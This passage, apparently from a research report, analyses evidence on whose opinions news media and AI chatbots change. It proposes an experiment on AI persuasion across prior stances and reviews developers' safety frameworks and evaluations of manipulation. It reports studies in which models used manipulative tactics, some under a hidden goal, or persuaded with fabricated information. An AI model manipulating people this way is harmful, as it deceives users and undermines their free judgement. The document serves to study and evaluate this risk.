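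average of (views × effect per view) = average views × average effect + covariance

where the covariance is negative if the people who see the most are the least affected. Suppose half of all users see four sceptical stories each and lose half a point per story, because they already doubted the vaccine and have little further to fall. The other half see none, but would lose 1.5 points per story if they did. Average views are 2 and the average effect is 1 point, which suggests a fall of 2 points per user. The real fall is 2 points in one half and none in the other, an average of 1.

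If people in the middle see many of these stories and are also easy to persuade, the estimate is instead too low. To find out, researchers would need to know who saw each story as well as how many people did. The finding about reach is more reliable than the exact totals, because an error of this size is far too small to explain the difference between 2.28 and 0.05.

### When people read news they didn't choose

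Experiments can separate the choice of news from its effect by asking people what they would like to read and then assigning them an article at random. *Persuading the Enemy* (de Benedictis-Kessner, Baum and colleagues, 2019) did this with 7,298 Americans. Each person chose among articles from Fox, the liberal channel MSNBC and the Food Network, which stood in for entertainment. After some unrelated questions, half read an article from whichever source they wanted, and the other half read one from a source picked at random. The Fox and MSNBC articles were nearly identical, except that Fox's opposed legalising marijuana and MSNBC's supported it.

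When people could choose, those who read Fox gave answers 16 points more conservative than those who read MSNBC, on a scale from 0 to 100. This gap combines the effect of the articles with the differences that were there already. The random half of the experiment isolates the effect of reading Fox instead of MSNBC:

| Source people said they preferred | Effect of reading Fox instead of MSNBC |
|---|---|
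| Entertainment | 4 points more conservative |
| Fox | 3.5 points more conservative |
| MSNBC | Smaller, and not statistically significant |

Most of the 16-point gap therefore came from differences between the people who chose each source. The articles still had an effect, including on people who would not otherwise have read about politics.

People who prefer entertainment are not necessarily moderates. They were somewhat less partisan than the rest, since 42% of people with no party preference chose the Food Network, compared with 31% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans. But someone who prefers entertainment can still be firmly against marijuana. The experiment also does not establish that this group is the easiest to persuade. Its result is half a point from the Fox group's, and a significant result in one group and an insignificant one in another do not by themselves show that the two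 groups differ.

Errors in what people say they prefer would also make groups look more alike than they are, as de Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues point out. Suppose the true effect is 6 points in one group and 2 in another, but a fifth of the people in each misreported their preference and belong in the other group. The first group's measured effect would be 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.2 points, and the second's would be 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.8. The measured gap would be 2.4 points instead of 4.

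Four of the researchers later tested how much this matters in *Media Measurement Matters*, with a new lead author. In February 2018, Wittenberg, Baum and colleagues ran a similar experiment on education policy with 3,513 Americans, nearly all of whom had let a company track their web browsing. The browsing data showed what people read, which often differed from what they said they preferred. Only 64% of the participants with the most conservative news diets said they preferred Fox.

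The browsing records give the best experimental support so far for the idea that slanted news works mainly on moderates of some kind. Readers with moderate news diets moved modestly towards whichever side they read, though only the shift after Fox was statistically significant. Readers with liberal or conservative diets responded only to the outlet on their own side. MSNBC made those with liberal diets more liberal, and Fox made those with conservative diets slightly more conservative. When Wittenberg and colleagues sorted people by their stated preferences instead, the pattern nearly reversed, with small signs that each outlet moved people who preferred the other.

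A moderate news diet also doesn't show that a person holds moderate views. Wittenberg and colleagues scored news sites from about −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative) and averaged the scores of the sites each person visited. Fox's site scored 0.78 and MSNBC's −0.81, so a person who split their visits evenly between the two would average about −0.02 and count as moderate. That person might be undecided about school vouchers, or might have a strong opinion and like to keep up with what the other side is doing.

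How much news people read also seemed to matter. The third of participants with the smallest share of news in their browsing moved significantly towards the position of whichever outlet they read, Fox or MSNBC. The other two-thirds showed no detectable change. This fits what Zaller's model predicts when everyone has to read the message.

The differences between groups were often not statistically significant. Only 1,757 people read an article picked at random, and splitting them by three sources and three levels of news reading leaves about 195 in each group. The results are a reason to take seriously the idea that persuasion works mainly on moderates, but they are too imprecise to confirm it.

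### Like-minded news and paid viewing

A message can also change readers' views by moving them further towards their own side. Wittenberg and colleagues cite the political scientist Matthew Levendusky (2013), who argues that partisan media make people who already agree with them more extreme. Their own results fit this only in part, because when they classified people only by their visits to political and other serious news, readers with strongly slanted news diets no longer responded reliably to either side.

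If Levendusky is right, partisan news could affect committed people most often, because they see so much of it. Many measures would miss this. Jiang and colleagues' index, for example, would not change if a committed opponent's posts became angrier.

The opposite experiment is to have committed viewers watch the other side. In 2020, the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla recruited about 800 regular Fox viewers who almost never watched CNN. According to the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR, 2022), 92% were Republicans, and on average they reported watching 14 hours of Fox a week. The researchers assigned more than 300 of them to watch CNN instead for $15 an hour, with regular quizzes to check that they were paying attention. This group averaged nearly six hours of CNN a week.

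Watching CNN for a month taught these viewers new facts and moderated their attitudes, according to both the published paper's title and PoliSciData's *Watching Opposing News Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*. One reason may be that they heard about events Fox had left out. In *Priority Theme Spotlight*, an interview with the two researchers, Picot describes their evidence of "partisan coverage filtering", in which a network chooses what to report based on whether it helps the network's side.

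This suggests that committed partisans can be persuaded, which agrees with the AI experiments in which opponents changed their minds. The study included no moderates, though, so it can't show who would have moved most. Producing the exposure also required paying each person about $90 a week. Broockman, quoted by PolitiFact, attributes some of partisan media's power to the fact that "its consumers don't want to watch alternatives". These viewers were persuadable, but without the money they would have kept watching Fox. In the formula at the start of this section, their effect was well above zero, but their share exposed would have been close to zero without payment.

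### AI-written articles and posts

An article or post written by an AI reaches people through the same websites and feeds as one written by a reporter, so the evidence on who sees news should apply to it fairly directly. An AI-written article also lacks the back-and-forth of a conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* measured the difference this makes by having some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of talking with the model that wrote it. Conversation moved opinions further than the message did, by 2.94 points (41%) with GPT-4o and 3.60 points (52%) with GPT-4.5.

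These figures imply that the messages alone moved people by about 7 points (2.94 / 0.41 = 7.2 and 3.60 / 0.52 = 6.9). That is a large effect for 200 words, and most of the effect of a conversation. But the researchers paid participants, and people scrolling through a feed often read only the headline. In the Facebook study, even false claims about the vaccine lowered intentions by only 1.5 points. The comparison is loose because the two studies measured different things, but it suggests that posts in a real feed would persuade people much less than messages in an experiment.

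Reach can easily make up for this. Suppose that 300 people in a town of 1,000 see a post that moves each of them by 1 point, while 10 people talk to a chatbot that moves each of them by 10 points. The post shifts average opinion in the town by 0.3 points and the chatbot shifts it by 0.1, so the chatbot would need 30 users to match the post.

People also read news week after week. If one article moves a reader by 1 point and a fifth of the accumulated effect fades each week, reading one article every week would eventually produce a lasting shift of 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 points. This generously assumes that the fiftieth article works as well as the first. In the same experiments on AI persuasion, the effect of a single conversation with GPT-4o also faded, with 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remaining after a month.

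AI makes articles much cheaper to write, but people have no more time to read them. A thousand new stories about vaccine side effects would be spread across roughly the same readers, so most would probably get very few. The *Chicago Tribune* story spread because of its headline and the people who passed it on, and perhaps because readers knew the newspaper. AI-written text is therefore likely to matter most when an established outlet, a popular account or a platform's recommendations bring it to a large audience.

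A message needn't be false to have an effect. In one condition of the AI experiments, researchers told a model to use fabricated information. Its claims became less accurate, but it was no more persuasive than a model told to use facts and evidence. An AI that wrote many accurate stories about rare vaccine injuries could have the same effect as the unflagged stories on Facebook, without giving fact-checkers anything false to flag.

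The group that moves most would then depend on where the text appears. In a Facebook group for people who distrust vaccines, nearly every reader is already opposed, so an anti-vaccine article can harden their views or encourage them to act, but it can convert hardly anyone. On a local news site, the same article would reach parents with every prior view, including many who had not thought about vaccines since their child's last appointment.

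### Paid and voluntary conversations

Unlike a post, a conversation requires the person to keep replying. Participants in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* could stop after two turns and still be paid, yet they averaged seven turns and nine minutes, which suggests that many people will carry on once they have started. But these people had signed up to do online studies and passed a writing test, and the researchers doubt whether the public would sustain demanding political discussions with an AI. In the HPV vaccine trial, more parents dropped out of the two chatbot groups than out of the group that read government information, even though they were being paid.

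The experiments also fixed the topics. For the first set of conversations, the researchers picked ten policy positions with moderate public support, so that opinions had room to rise or fall. The results may therefore not carry over to a question such as childhood vaccination, on which most people are already near one end of the scale. Moderate public support doesn't mean that the participants were moderates, since a policy can have 50% support because everyone is torn or because half the country strongly favors it and half strongly opposes it.

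The average effect was 15.2 points among participants who initially disagreed with the AI's position, compared with 9.4 among all participants. This gap of 5.8 points grew to 10.6 for the most persuasive version of the AI, roughly in proportion to the effect. Coppock's adverts could not show whether differences between groups stay small as messages get stronger. These figures suggest they don't, although ceiling effects will explain some of the gap.

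Choosing the audience may therefore matter more than tailoring the argument. Giving the AI personal information about the participant, such as their initial opinion and reasons for it, added only 0.43 points on average (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). Talking only to people who disagreed, instead of to everyone, would have raised the average effect by 5.8 points, about 13 times as much. A campaign could do this only if those people were willing to talk.

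The experiments can't measure that willingness because they assigned the conversations, as did the petition experiments. Who chooses to discuss politics or vaccines with a chatbot could change the overall pattern even if the effects stayed the same. If a conversation moves opponents by 15 points and people in the middle by 10, people in the middle will still shift more as a group if they are more than one and a half times as likely to have one. This seems plausible for vaccines, since an undecided parent has an obvious reason to ask questions and a firm opponent may feel that the matter is closed.

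But the people who start such conversations may respond differently from the rest of their group. An opponent who asks a chatbot whether the measles vaccine is safe may already be reconsidering, and could be persuaded more than the typical opponent in an experiment. Another may ask for a list of the vaccine's dangers and stop reading when the answer contradicts their view. Voluntary conversations could therefore be more or less persuasive than paid ones, depending on which kind of user is more common.

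Some people will also encounter persuasion in a conversation about something else. A father who asks a chatbot about his daughter's fever may get a paragraph about her missed vaccinations, although he would never have opened an article about vaccines. He resembles the people in *Persuading the Enemy* who wanted to read about food but were assigned to read about marijuana policy. Their views moved about as far as those of people who had wanted Fox, so people who aren't interested in a topic won't necessarily resist persuasion about it. If general-purpose chatbots often bring up vaccines in this way, their audience will be more like the assigned audience of an experiment than the self-selected audience of partisan news.

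## How to test AI persuasion across prior stances

One well-designed experiment could settle much of the disagreement about whose views change most. It could test arguments for and against recommending a yearly Covid booster to healthy adults under 40. Health authorities in different countries have given different advice on this, so an AI can argue either side without saying anything false. An experiment that argued against the measles vaccine would be much harder to justify.

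Participants talk with one of three chatbots. One argues for the booster, one argues against it, and the third, an active control, discusses an unrelated topic such as holiday plans. The two persuasive chatbots use fact sheets that doctors have checked, and reviewers read a sample of the conversations to see how often the AI strays from the facts.

### Before the conversation

About a week beforehand, participants rate their agreement with the recommendation from 0 to 100. The question appears among others on unrelated topics so that it doesn't reveal the study's purpose.

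Researchers should separately ask participants how sure they are of their ratings. An answer like "fairly sure" can't be converted into points on the scale, so researchers should also ask for the lowest and highest ratings participants can imagine giving after reading up on the subject. Someone who answers 10 with a range of 0 to 20 is a firmer opponent than someone who answers 10 with a range of 0 to 50. Researchers can then compare moderates with opponents who are equally unsure, and see how much of any difference in persuasion between the two groups is associated with certainty.

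Participants rate the recommendation again just before the conversation. The first rating places them in a stance band, and the second is the baseline for measuring change. People who gave an unusually extreme first rating will mostly have drifted back by the second, so less drift remains to distort the results, and the neutral chat measures how much.

The bands might be 0 to 30 for opponents, 31 to 69 for moderates and 70 to 100 for supporters. Researchers should publish these cutoffs and their main comparison before they collect any data. Otherwise they could try several cutoffs and report whichever gave the most striking result.

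Within each band, a computer assigns a third of the participants to each chatbot. A firm supporter is then as likely as a firm opponent to hear the case against the booster. The chatbots don't receive anyone's ratings, because they could use them to give one group better arguments. They will still adapt to what people say, so researchers who want everyone to see identical arguments could add a group that reads a fixed text.

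### How many people it takes

The number of participants depends on how much final ratings vary for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. If ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points and people's earlier ratings correlate with their final ones at 0.87, the variation left over has a standard deviation of 30 × √(1 − 0.87²), or about 15 points. This is the residual standard deviation. The number of people needed in each arm (each randomly assigned group) is

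n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 15² / (difference to detect)²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 from 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

| What the experiment should detect | People per arm |
|---|---|
| An average effect of 2 points | about 880 |
| A 2-point difference between the effects in two equal halves of the sample | about 3,500 |
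| A 1-point difference between those effects | about 14,000 |

The second row is four times the first because the difference between two halves has twice the standard error of the overall effect. The third is four times the second because the difference to detect is half as large. Multiplying these two factors gives the 16 in the rule of thumb Gelman and colleagues cite.

Researchers can test more efficiently whether moderates are easier to persuade by averaging over both sides of the argument. They average the favourable and unfavourable chatbots' effects on moderates, then compare the result with the average of the favourable chatbot's effect on opponents and the unfavourable chatbot's effect on supporters. An effect is positive when people move towards the chatbot's position. The psychedelics results also allowed this comparison.

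Each average includes both chatbots once, so the comparison stays fair even if the case for one side is stronger. Suppose the favourable chatbot moves everyone by 8 points and the unfavourable one by 4. Both averages are then 6, and the difference is zero, as it should be. Nobody in this comparison is close to the end of the scale that the chatbot is pushing them towards.

With m people in each combination of band and chatbot, the variance of this comparison is 1.5 × 15² / m. Moderates contribute only a third of that, because their answers after the neutral chat cancel out when the two effects are averaged. Detecting a 2-point difference takes

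m = 1.5 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 15² / 2² ≈ 660

Three bands and three chatbots make nine combinations, or about 6,000 people in all.

Nearly 2,000 of them must be opponents, and they may be hard to find. In the 2020 survey of attitudes to a future Covid vaccine, 6% of British respondents and 15% of Americans said they would definitely refuse it. If opponents of the booster were as rare, researchers would have to screen about 33,000 Britons or 13,000 Americans. Opposition to a yearly booster is probably more common than that, and some survey companies already have their members' answers to vaccine questions. But recruiting 6,000 people without screening could produce only 360 opponents, or 120 for each chatbot. The margin of error on a chatbot's effect on them would then be about 3.8 points either way.

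With 660 people per combination, researchers can expect to detect a difference as small as about 3.3 points between how far opponents and moderates move after talking to the favourable chatbot. Detecting a 2-point difference would take about 1,760 people per combination, or nearly 16,000 overall.

Extra comparisons also raise the risk of false positives. If there are no real differences, six independent tests at the 5% level have a 26% chance of producing at least one significant result (1 − 0.95⁶). The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05 / 6 = 0.0083. The 1.96 in the formula then rises to 2.64, so the experiment needs about 54% more people. Researchers can avoid most of this increase by naming one main comparison in advance and treating the others as exploratory.

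### Reading the results

Comparing bands is easy to explain, but it treats someone at 30 as an opponent and someone at 31 as a moderate, so researchers should also estimate how the effect changes along the whole scale. A straight line can miss a peak in the middle. If the chatbot moves people at 10 by 2 points, people at 50 by 6 and people at 90 by 2, the best-fitting line is flat at 3.3 points, and researchers could wrongly conclude that stance makes no difference. Several of the AI experiments tested only for a straight-line trend. A spline, which joins several short curves smoothly, can show a peak wherever it occurs, although its estimates will be uncertain near the ends if few people start there.

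Points, log-odds and conversions can each make a different stance band look the most persuadable, so researchers should report all three. They should also measure behaviour, for example by showing everyone the same link for booking a booster. If 30% of moderates would book after a neutral chat, detecting a rise to 35% takes about 1,370 moderates in each condition. That is twice the number planned here, so the results on behaviour within each band will probably be imprecise.

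A follow-up survey a month or two later would show whether the changes last. In earlier AI experiments, around 40% of the immediate effect remained after a month. If a 2-point gap in effect between stances shrank by the same proportion, to 0.8 points, detecting it would take (2 / 0.8)² = 6.25 times as many people. The follow-up can therefore measure how long persuasion lasts on average, but probably not whether it lasts longer in one band than in another.

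The follow-up also conflicts with the duty to debrief participants. People who heard the case against the booster should find out immediately what the chatbot's instructions were, what it left out and what their own health authority recommends. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind's researchers debriefed participants with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz. A good debrief should undo some of the persuasion, so the follow-up can't show how long the unfavourable chatbot's effect would have lasted without the debrief. If an ethics committee agrees, researchers could debrief the favourable and neutral chatbots' groups after the follow-up. Comparing those two groups would show how long the favourable chatbot's effect lasts, and comparing the unfavourable chatbot's group with the neutral one would show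 whether the debrief worked.

Because the experiment deliberately recruits many opponents, its overall average doesn't apply to any real audience. Suppose the favourable chatbot moves opponents by 4 points, moderates by 6 and supporters by 2. The average over three equal bands is 4. For an audience that is 10% opposed, 30% moderate and 60% supportive, it is

0.1 × 4 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.4 points

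Reweighting like this corrects for how many people hold each stance, but not for differences between people who would choose to talk to a chatbot about vaccines and people who are paid to take part in a study.

### How the frontier-model benchmark compares

The closest existing experiments are in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, March 2026). They tested seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on 19,145 participants. Newer models have since overtaken all seven. The issues were whether to raise the US federal minimum wage to $15 an hour and whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower college fees that states charge their residents.

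In the first experiment, every persuasive chatbot argued for the lower fees or against the higher minimum wage, whatever the participant already thought. AI raised support for the lower fees by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign-style video. Chen and colleagues recorded people's views beforehand, so they could have compared supporters and opponents who heard the same side of the argument, but their published results don't include that comparison.

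The second experiment does have results by prior stance, but its chatbots always argued against the participant's existing view. The table shows simple averages of the four models' effects.

| Prior stance | Effect on a yes-or-no measure | Effect on a five-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Against lower fees | 25 percentage points | 0.73 |
| For lower fees | 7 percentage points | 0.24 |
| Against a higher minimum wage | 17 percentage points | 0.43 |
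| For a higher minimum wage | 13 percentage points | 0.64 |

On the minimum wage, all four models appear to persuade opponents more on the yes-or-no measure and supporters more on the five-point scale. Chance could easily explain the yes-or-no gap, but it is harder to dismiss the five-point gap, at least for Claude and Grok. A researcher who reported only one measure could conclude that either group is more persuadable, depending on which measure they chose.

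On college fees, opponents moved between three and four times as far as supporters, depending on the measure. Chen and colleagues point out that this could reflect the people, the arguments or the sample. Moderates would have helped to separate these explanations, because they could have heard arguments from either side and had room to move in either direction. If both sides' arguments had moved them equally, the difference between supporters and opponents would more likely be due to the people. But the question about prior views did not allow neutral answers, so the experiment had no group of moderates.

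The instructions given to the AI also affected the benchmark's results. Telling GPT-5 to rely on information reduced its effect from 20 percentage points to 11, but the same instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 17 to 20. A test of how persuasive a model can be therefore needs several sets of instructions. The booster experiment ties its chatbots to fact sheets, which could make some models look less persuasive than they are.

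### What reviews of the field leave out

We can't yet learn how prior stance affects AI persuasion by combining existing studies. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 results from seven studies with 17,422 participants. It found a difference of 0.02 standard deviations between AI and human persuaders, too small to distinguish from zero. The humans were also trying to persuade, so this doesn't mean that AI had no effect. The newest model in the studies was Claude 3.7, and later models have done better against human persuaders.

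About 76% of the variation in results reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. Hölbling and colleagues examined whether these differences could be explained by the AI model, the subject, and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message. Together these factors accounted for 82% of the differences between studies, but with only 12 results, a statistical model with several factors can fit well by accident. The researchers also recorded features such as text length and where participants came from, but not participants' prior stance.

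Noels and colleagues surveyed studies up to October 2025. They recorded whether each experiment randomly assigned participants, measured their opinions beforehand and followed up with them, but not whether it reported effects by prior stance.

A future meta-analysis would need each participant's answers, so that reviewers could compare people with different prior stances within the same experiment. Adding each study's average stance wouldn't be enough. If a study with many opponents concerned nuclear power and one with few concerned recycling, any difference in persuasion could come from the topic.

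### What companies and regulators ask for

Company safety policies give developers little reason to collect such data. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three kinds of capability that the company tracks closely and five more that it researches, but persuasion is on neither list. Goldman and Kahn reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) that the company no longer considered mass manipulation a critical risk.

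OpenAI's framework covers only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if the harm would also be immediate or impossible to remedy. A gradual loss of trust in vaccines might not qualify, even if it eventually led to many deaths. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework, so these rules may change.

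A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), does name harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. The framework explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and follows the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. It sets out tiers of capability for the other three risks, which are cyberattacks, weapons such as biological agents, and loss of control, but not for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing models beforehand.

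Monitoring could catch someone using a chatbot to run a network of fake accounts. But it is a poor way to find out whose opinions changed, because the company usually won't know what people thought beforehand and has no comparison group.

Companies that sign the voluntary EU code must assess the risk of harmful manipulation, but they have considerable freedom in how they do so. Akbulut and colleagues observe that the code and the EU's AI Act define manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes. For example, the Act bans subliminal techniques only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Neither the code nor OpenAI's framework requires or recommends breaking down results by prior stance.

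In a study by Akbulut and colleagues, Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed public policy, investments or food supplements with the AI. The researchers invented the funds and supplements to avoid causing real harm. The company used the results in the safety information it published with the model.

These tests separate people who leaned against the AI's position from people who already leaned toward it. In the first group, the researchers counted those who crossed the midpoint of a 0-to-100 scale. In the second, they counted those whose belief became stronger. This grouping can't show whether people in the middle are easier to persuade, because it puts someone who starts at 49 in the same group as someone who starts at 1. People who start at exactly 50 are grouped with those who already agreed.

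The control group also limits the tests. Its members read cards that argued for one side, so the results measure how persuasive the AI was relative to the cards. In one version of the health test, the AI was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's beliefs. That could mean that the AI was weak or that the cards were good. Using a neutral chat as the control, as in the booster experiment, would avoid this ambiguity.

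Akbulut and colleagues also measured petition signing, but they offered each person a petition that matched their final opinion and counted only signatures on petitions that matched the AI's goal. Someone who still disagreed with the AI could not count as having acted, so the measure mixes changing people's minds with getting them to act. Showing everyone the same booking link separates the two effects.

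Other tests measure models' behaviour instead of people's opinions. *CogManip* (2026) had an AI judge score 13,000 samples of models' behaviour for signs of manipulation. Google DeepMind's results show why such scores can't replace experiments with people. In the policy discussions, Gemini used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its responses when the researchers told it to, and in 8.8% when they gave it only a hidden goal. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's beliefs or behaviour.

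According to Noels and colleagues, a 2024 Anthropic study found that its model Claude 3 Opus wrote arguments about as persuasive as people's. The arguments were about emerging policy issues, on which fewer people are likely to have firm views, so the study is of limited use for judging how people with firm views respond.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a study that researchers at the UK AI Security Institute helped to lead, reports a separate average effect for people who initially disagreed with the AI. That is more than most tests provide, but the study doesn't report one for moderates.

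### Can simulated people stand in for real ones?

The evidence so far suggests that AI models simulate people least reliably in the ways that matter for this test. If they could accurately simulate opponents, moderates and supporters, a test with thousands of simulated people in each band would cost very little, and researchers could create as many committed opponents as they wanted.

In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) had 391 people in Britain read Reddit comments on three topics, including universal basic income and weight-loss drugs. They recorded each person's opinion before and after, then asked six AI models to play that person. They gave the models the person's age, personality and other details, along with the same comments.

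The models could not infer people's initial opinions from these details. When Pohl and colleagues supplied the real initial opinions, five of the six models got the average final opinion about right, but their predictions for individuals were still off by 0.64 to 0.82 points on a five-point scale. The simulated opinions also changed more often than people's real opinions did, but by smaller amounts.

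Most of the models gave too many neutral answers and too few extreme ones, so a simulated population would tend to have too many moderates and too few committed supporters and opponents. It would also make persuasion look like a small shift in many people when it may be a large shift in a few.

AI models can simulate people's answers realistically and still misjudge how much a message changes them. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, simulated an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries had seen one of 11 messages about climate change or been in a control group. They compared three AI models with two standard statistical methods trained on the human data. The AI models' errors in predicting individual answers were only 7% larger, but their errors in estimating the messages' effects were about 9 percentage points, compared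 with 4 for the statistical methods.

An error of 9 points would hide a 2-point difference between moderates and opponents. Li and Ji used fairly small, older models, and newer ones may do better. But Li and Ji also found that making the simulated answers more realistic often made the estimated effects less accurate. Giving the models examples from similar people produced the most accurate answers but increased the error in the estimated effect in eight of nine cases.

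The simulations were particularly poor at predicting action. Among real people, belief in climate change correlated only 0.11 with action to help the environment. In one model's simulations, the correlation ranged from 0.39 to 0.75, depending on the model's instructions. Simulated people who change their minds are therefore too likely to act on their new beliefs, so they can't be trusted to show whether a chatbot persuades opponents or mobilises supporters.

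Describing a simulated person differently can also change the outcome. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports 41,904 trials of classic psychology experiments on AI agents. It found that one sentence describing the character could weaken, remove or reverse an effect. A researcher who adds "You are strongly opposed to vaccines" to the instructions may be measuring the model's response to that sentence more than anything about real opponents.

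Simulations might still be good enough to rank AI models by persuasiveness, but Moore and colleagues found that the ranking changed with the kind of simulated listener. Their own listener, which keeps track of related beliefs, responded less to a deliberately naive persuader than an ordinary language model did when it played the listener. This approach is promising, but nobody has shown that it can reproduce the differences between real people with different prior stances. For now, simulated participants are most useful for finding confusing questions and technical faults before real people take part.

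### Is the extra cost worth it?

If Coppock is right that persuasion affects everyone by about the same amount, most of the effort of testing across prior stances is unnecessary. A company that wants to know whether its new model is more persuasive than its last one can compare their average effects. At $4 a participant, an experiment with two groups of 880 costs about $7,000. An experiment that can detect a 1-point difference between two halves of the sample costs about $112,000. For the same money, the company could run the smaller experiment 16 times and test more models, topics and countries.

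The March benchmark gives this argument some support. In its second experiment, Grok 4 had the smallest effect in all four combinations of issue and prior stance, on both the yes-or-no measure and the five-point scale, so an average was enough to identify the least persuasive model. An average was less reliable for identifying the most persuasive model, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first in five of the eight comparisons and GPT-5 in the other three. On the yes-or-no measure, Claude led GPT-5 by 9 percentage points among opponents of the lower college fees, but GPT-5 led by 2 points among supporters.

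Averages are also comparable only if the samples contain a similar mix of stances or stance makes little difference. And a health agency can't learn from an average whether a chatbot could turn firm supporters of vaccination against it, which may worry the agency far more than a small shift among people who were already unsure.

It would be cheaper to keep most tests small but make them easy to combine. Asking about stance and certainty beforehand takes a minute or two, and the stance question also makes the estimate of the average effect more precise. If developers used the same questions and stance bands, included a neutral chat and released anonymous individual answers, other researchers could compare effects across stances within each test and pool the differences. Sixteen tests with 880 people per arm would give about 14,000 per arm, enough to detect a 1-point difference in effect between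 two equal halves of the sample.
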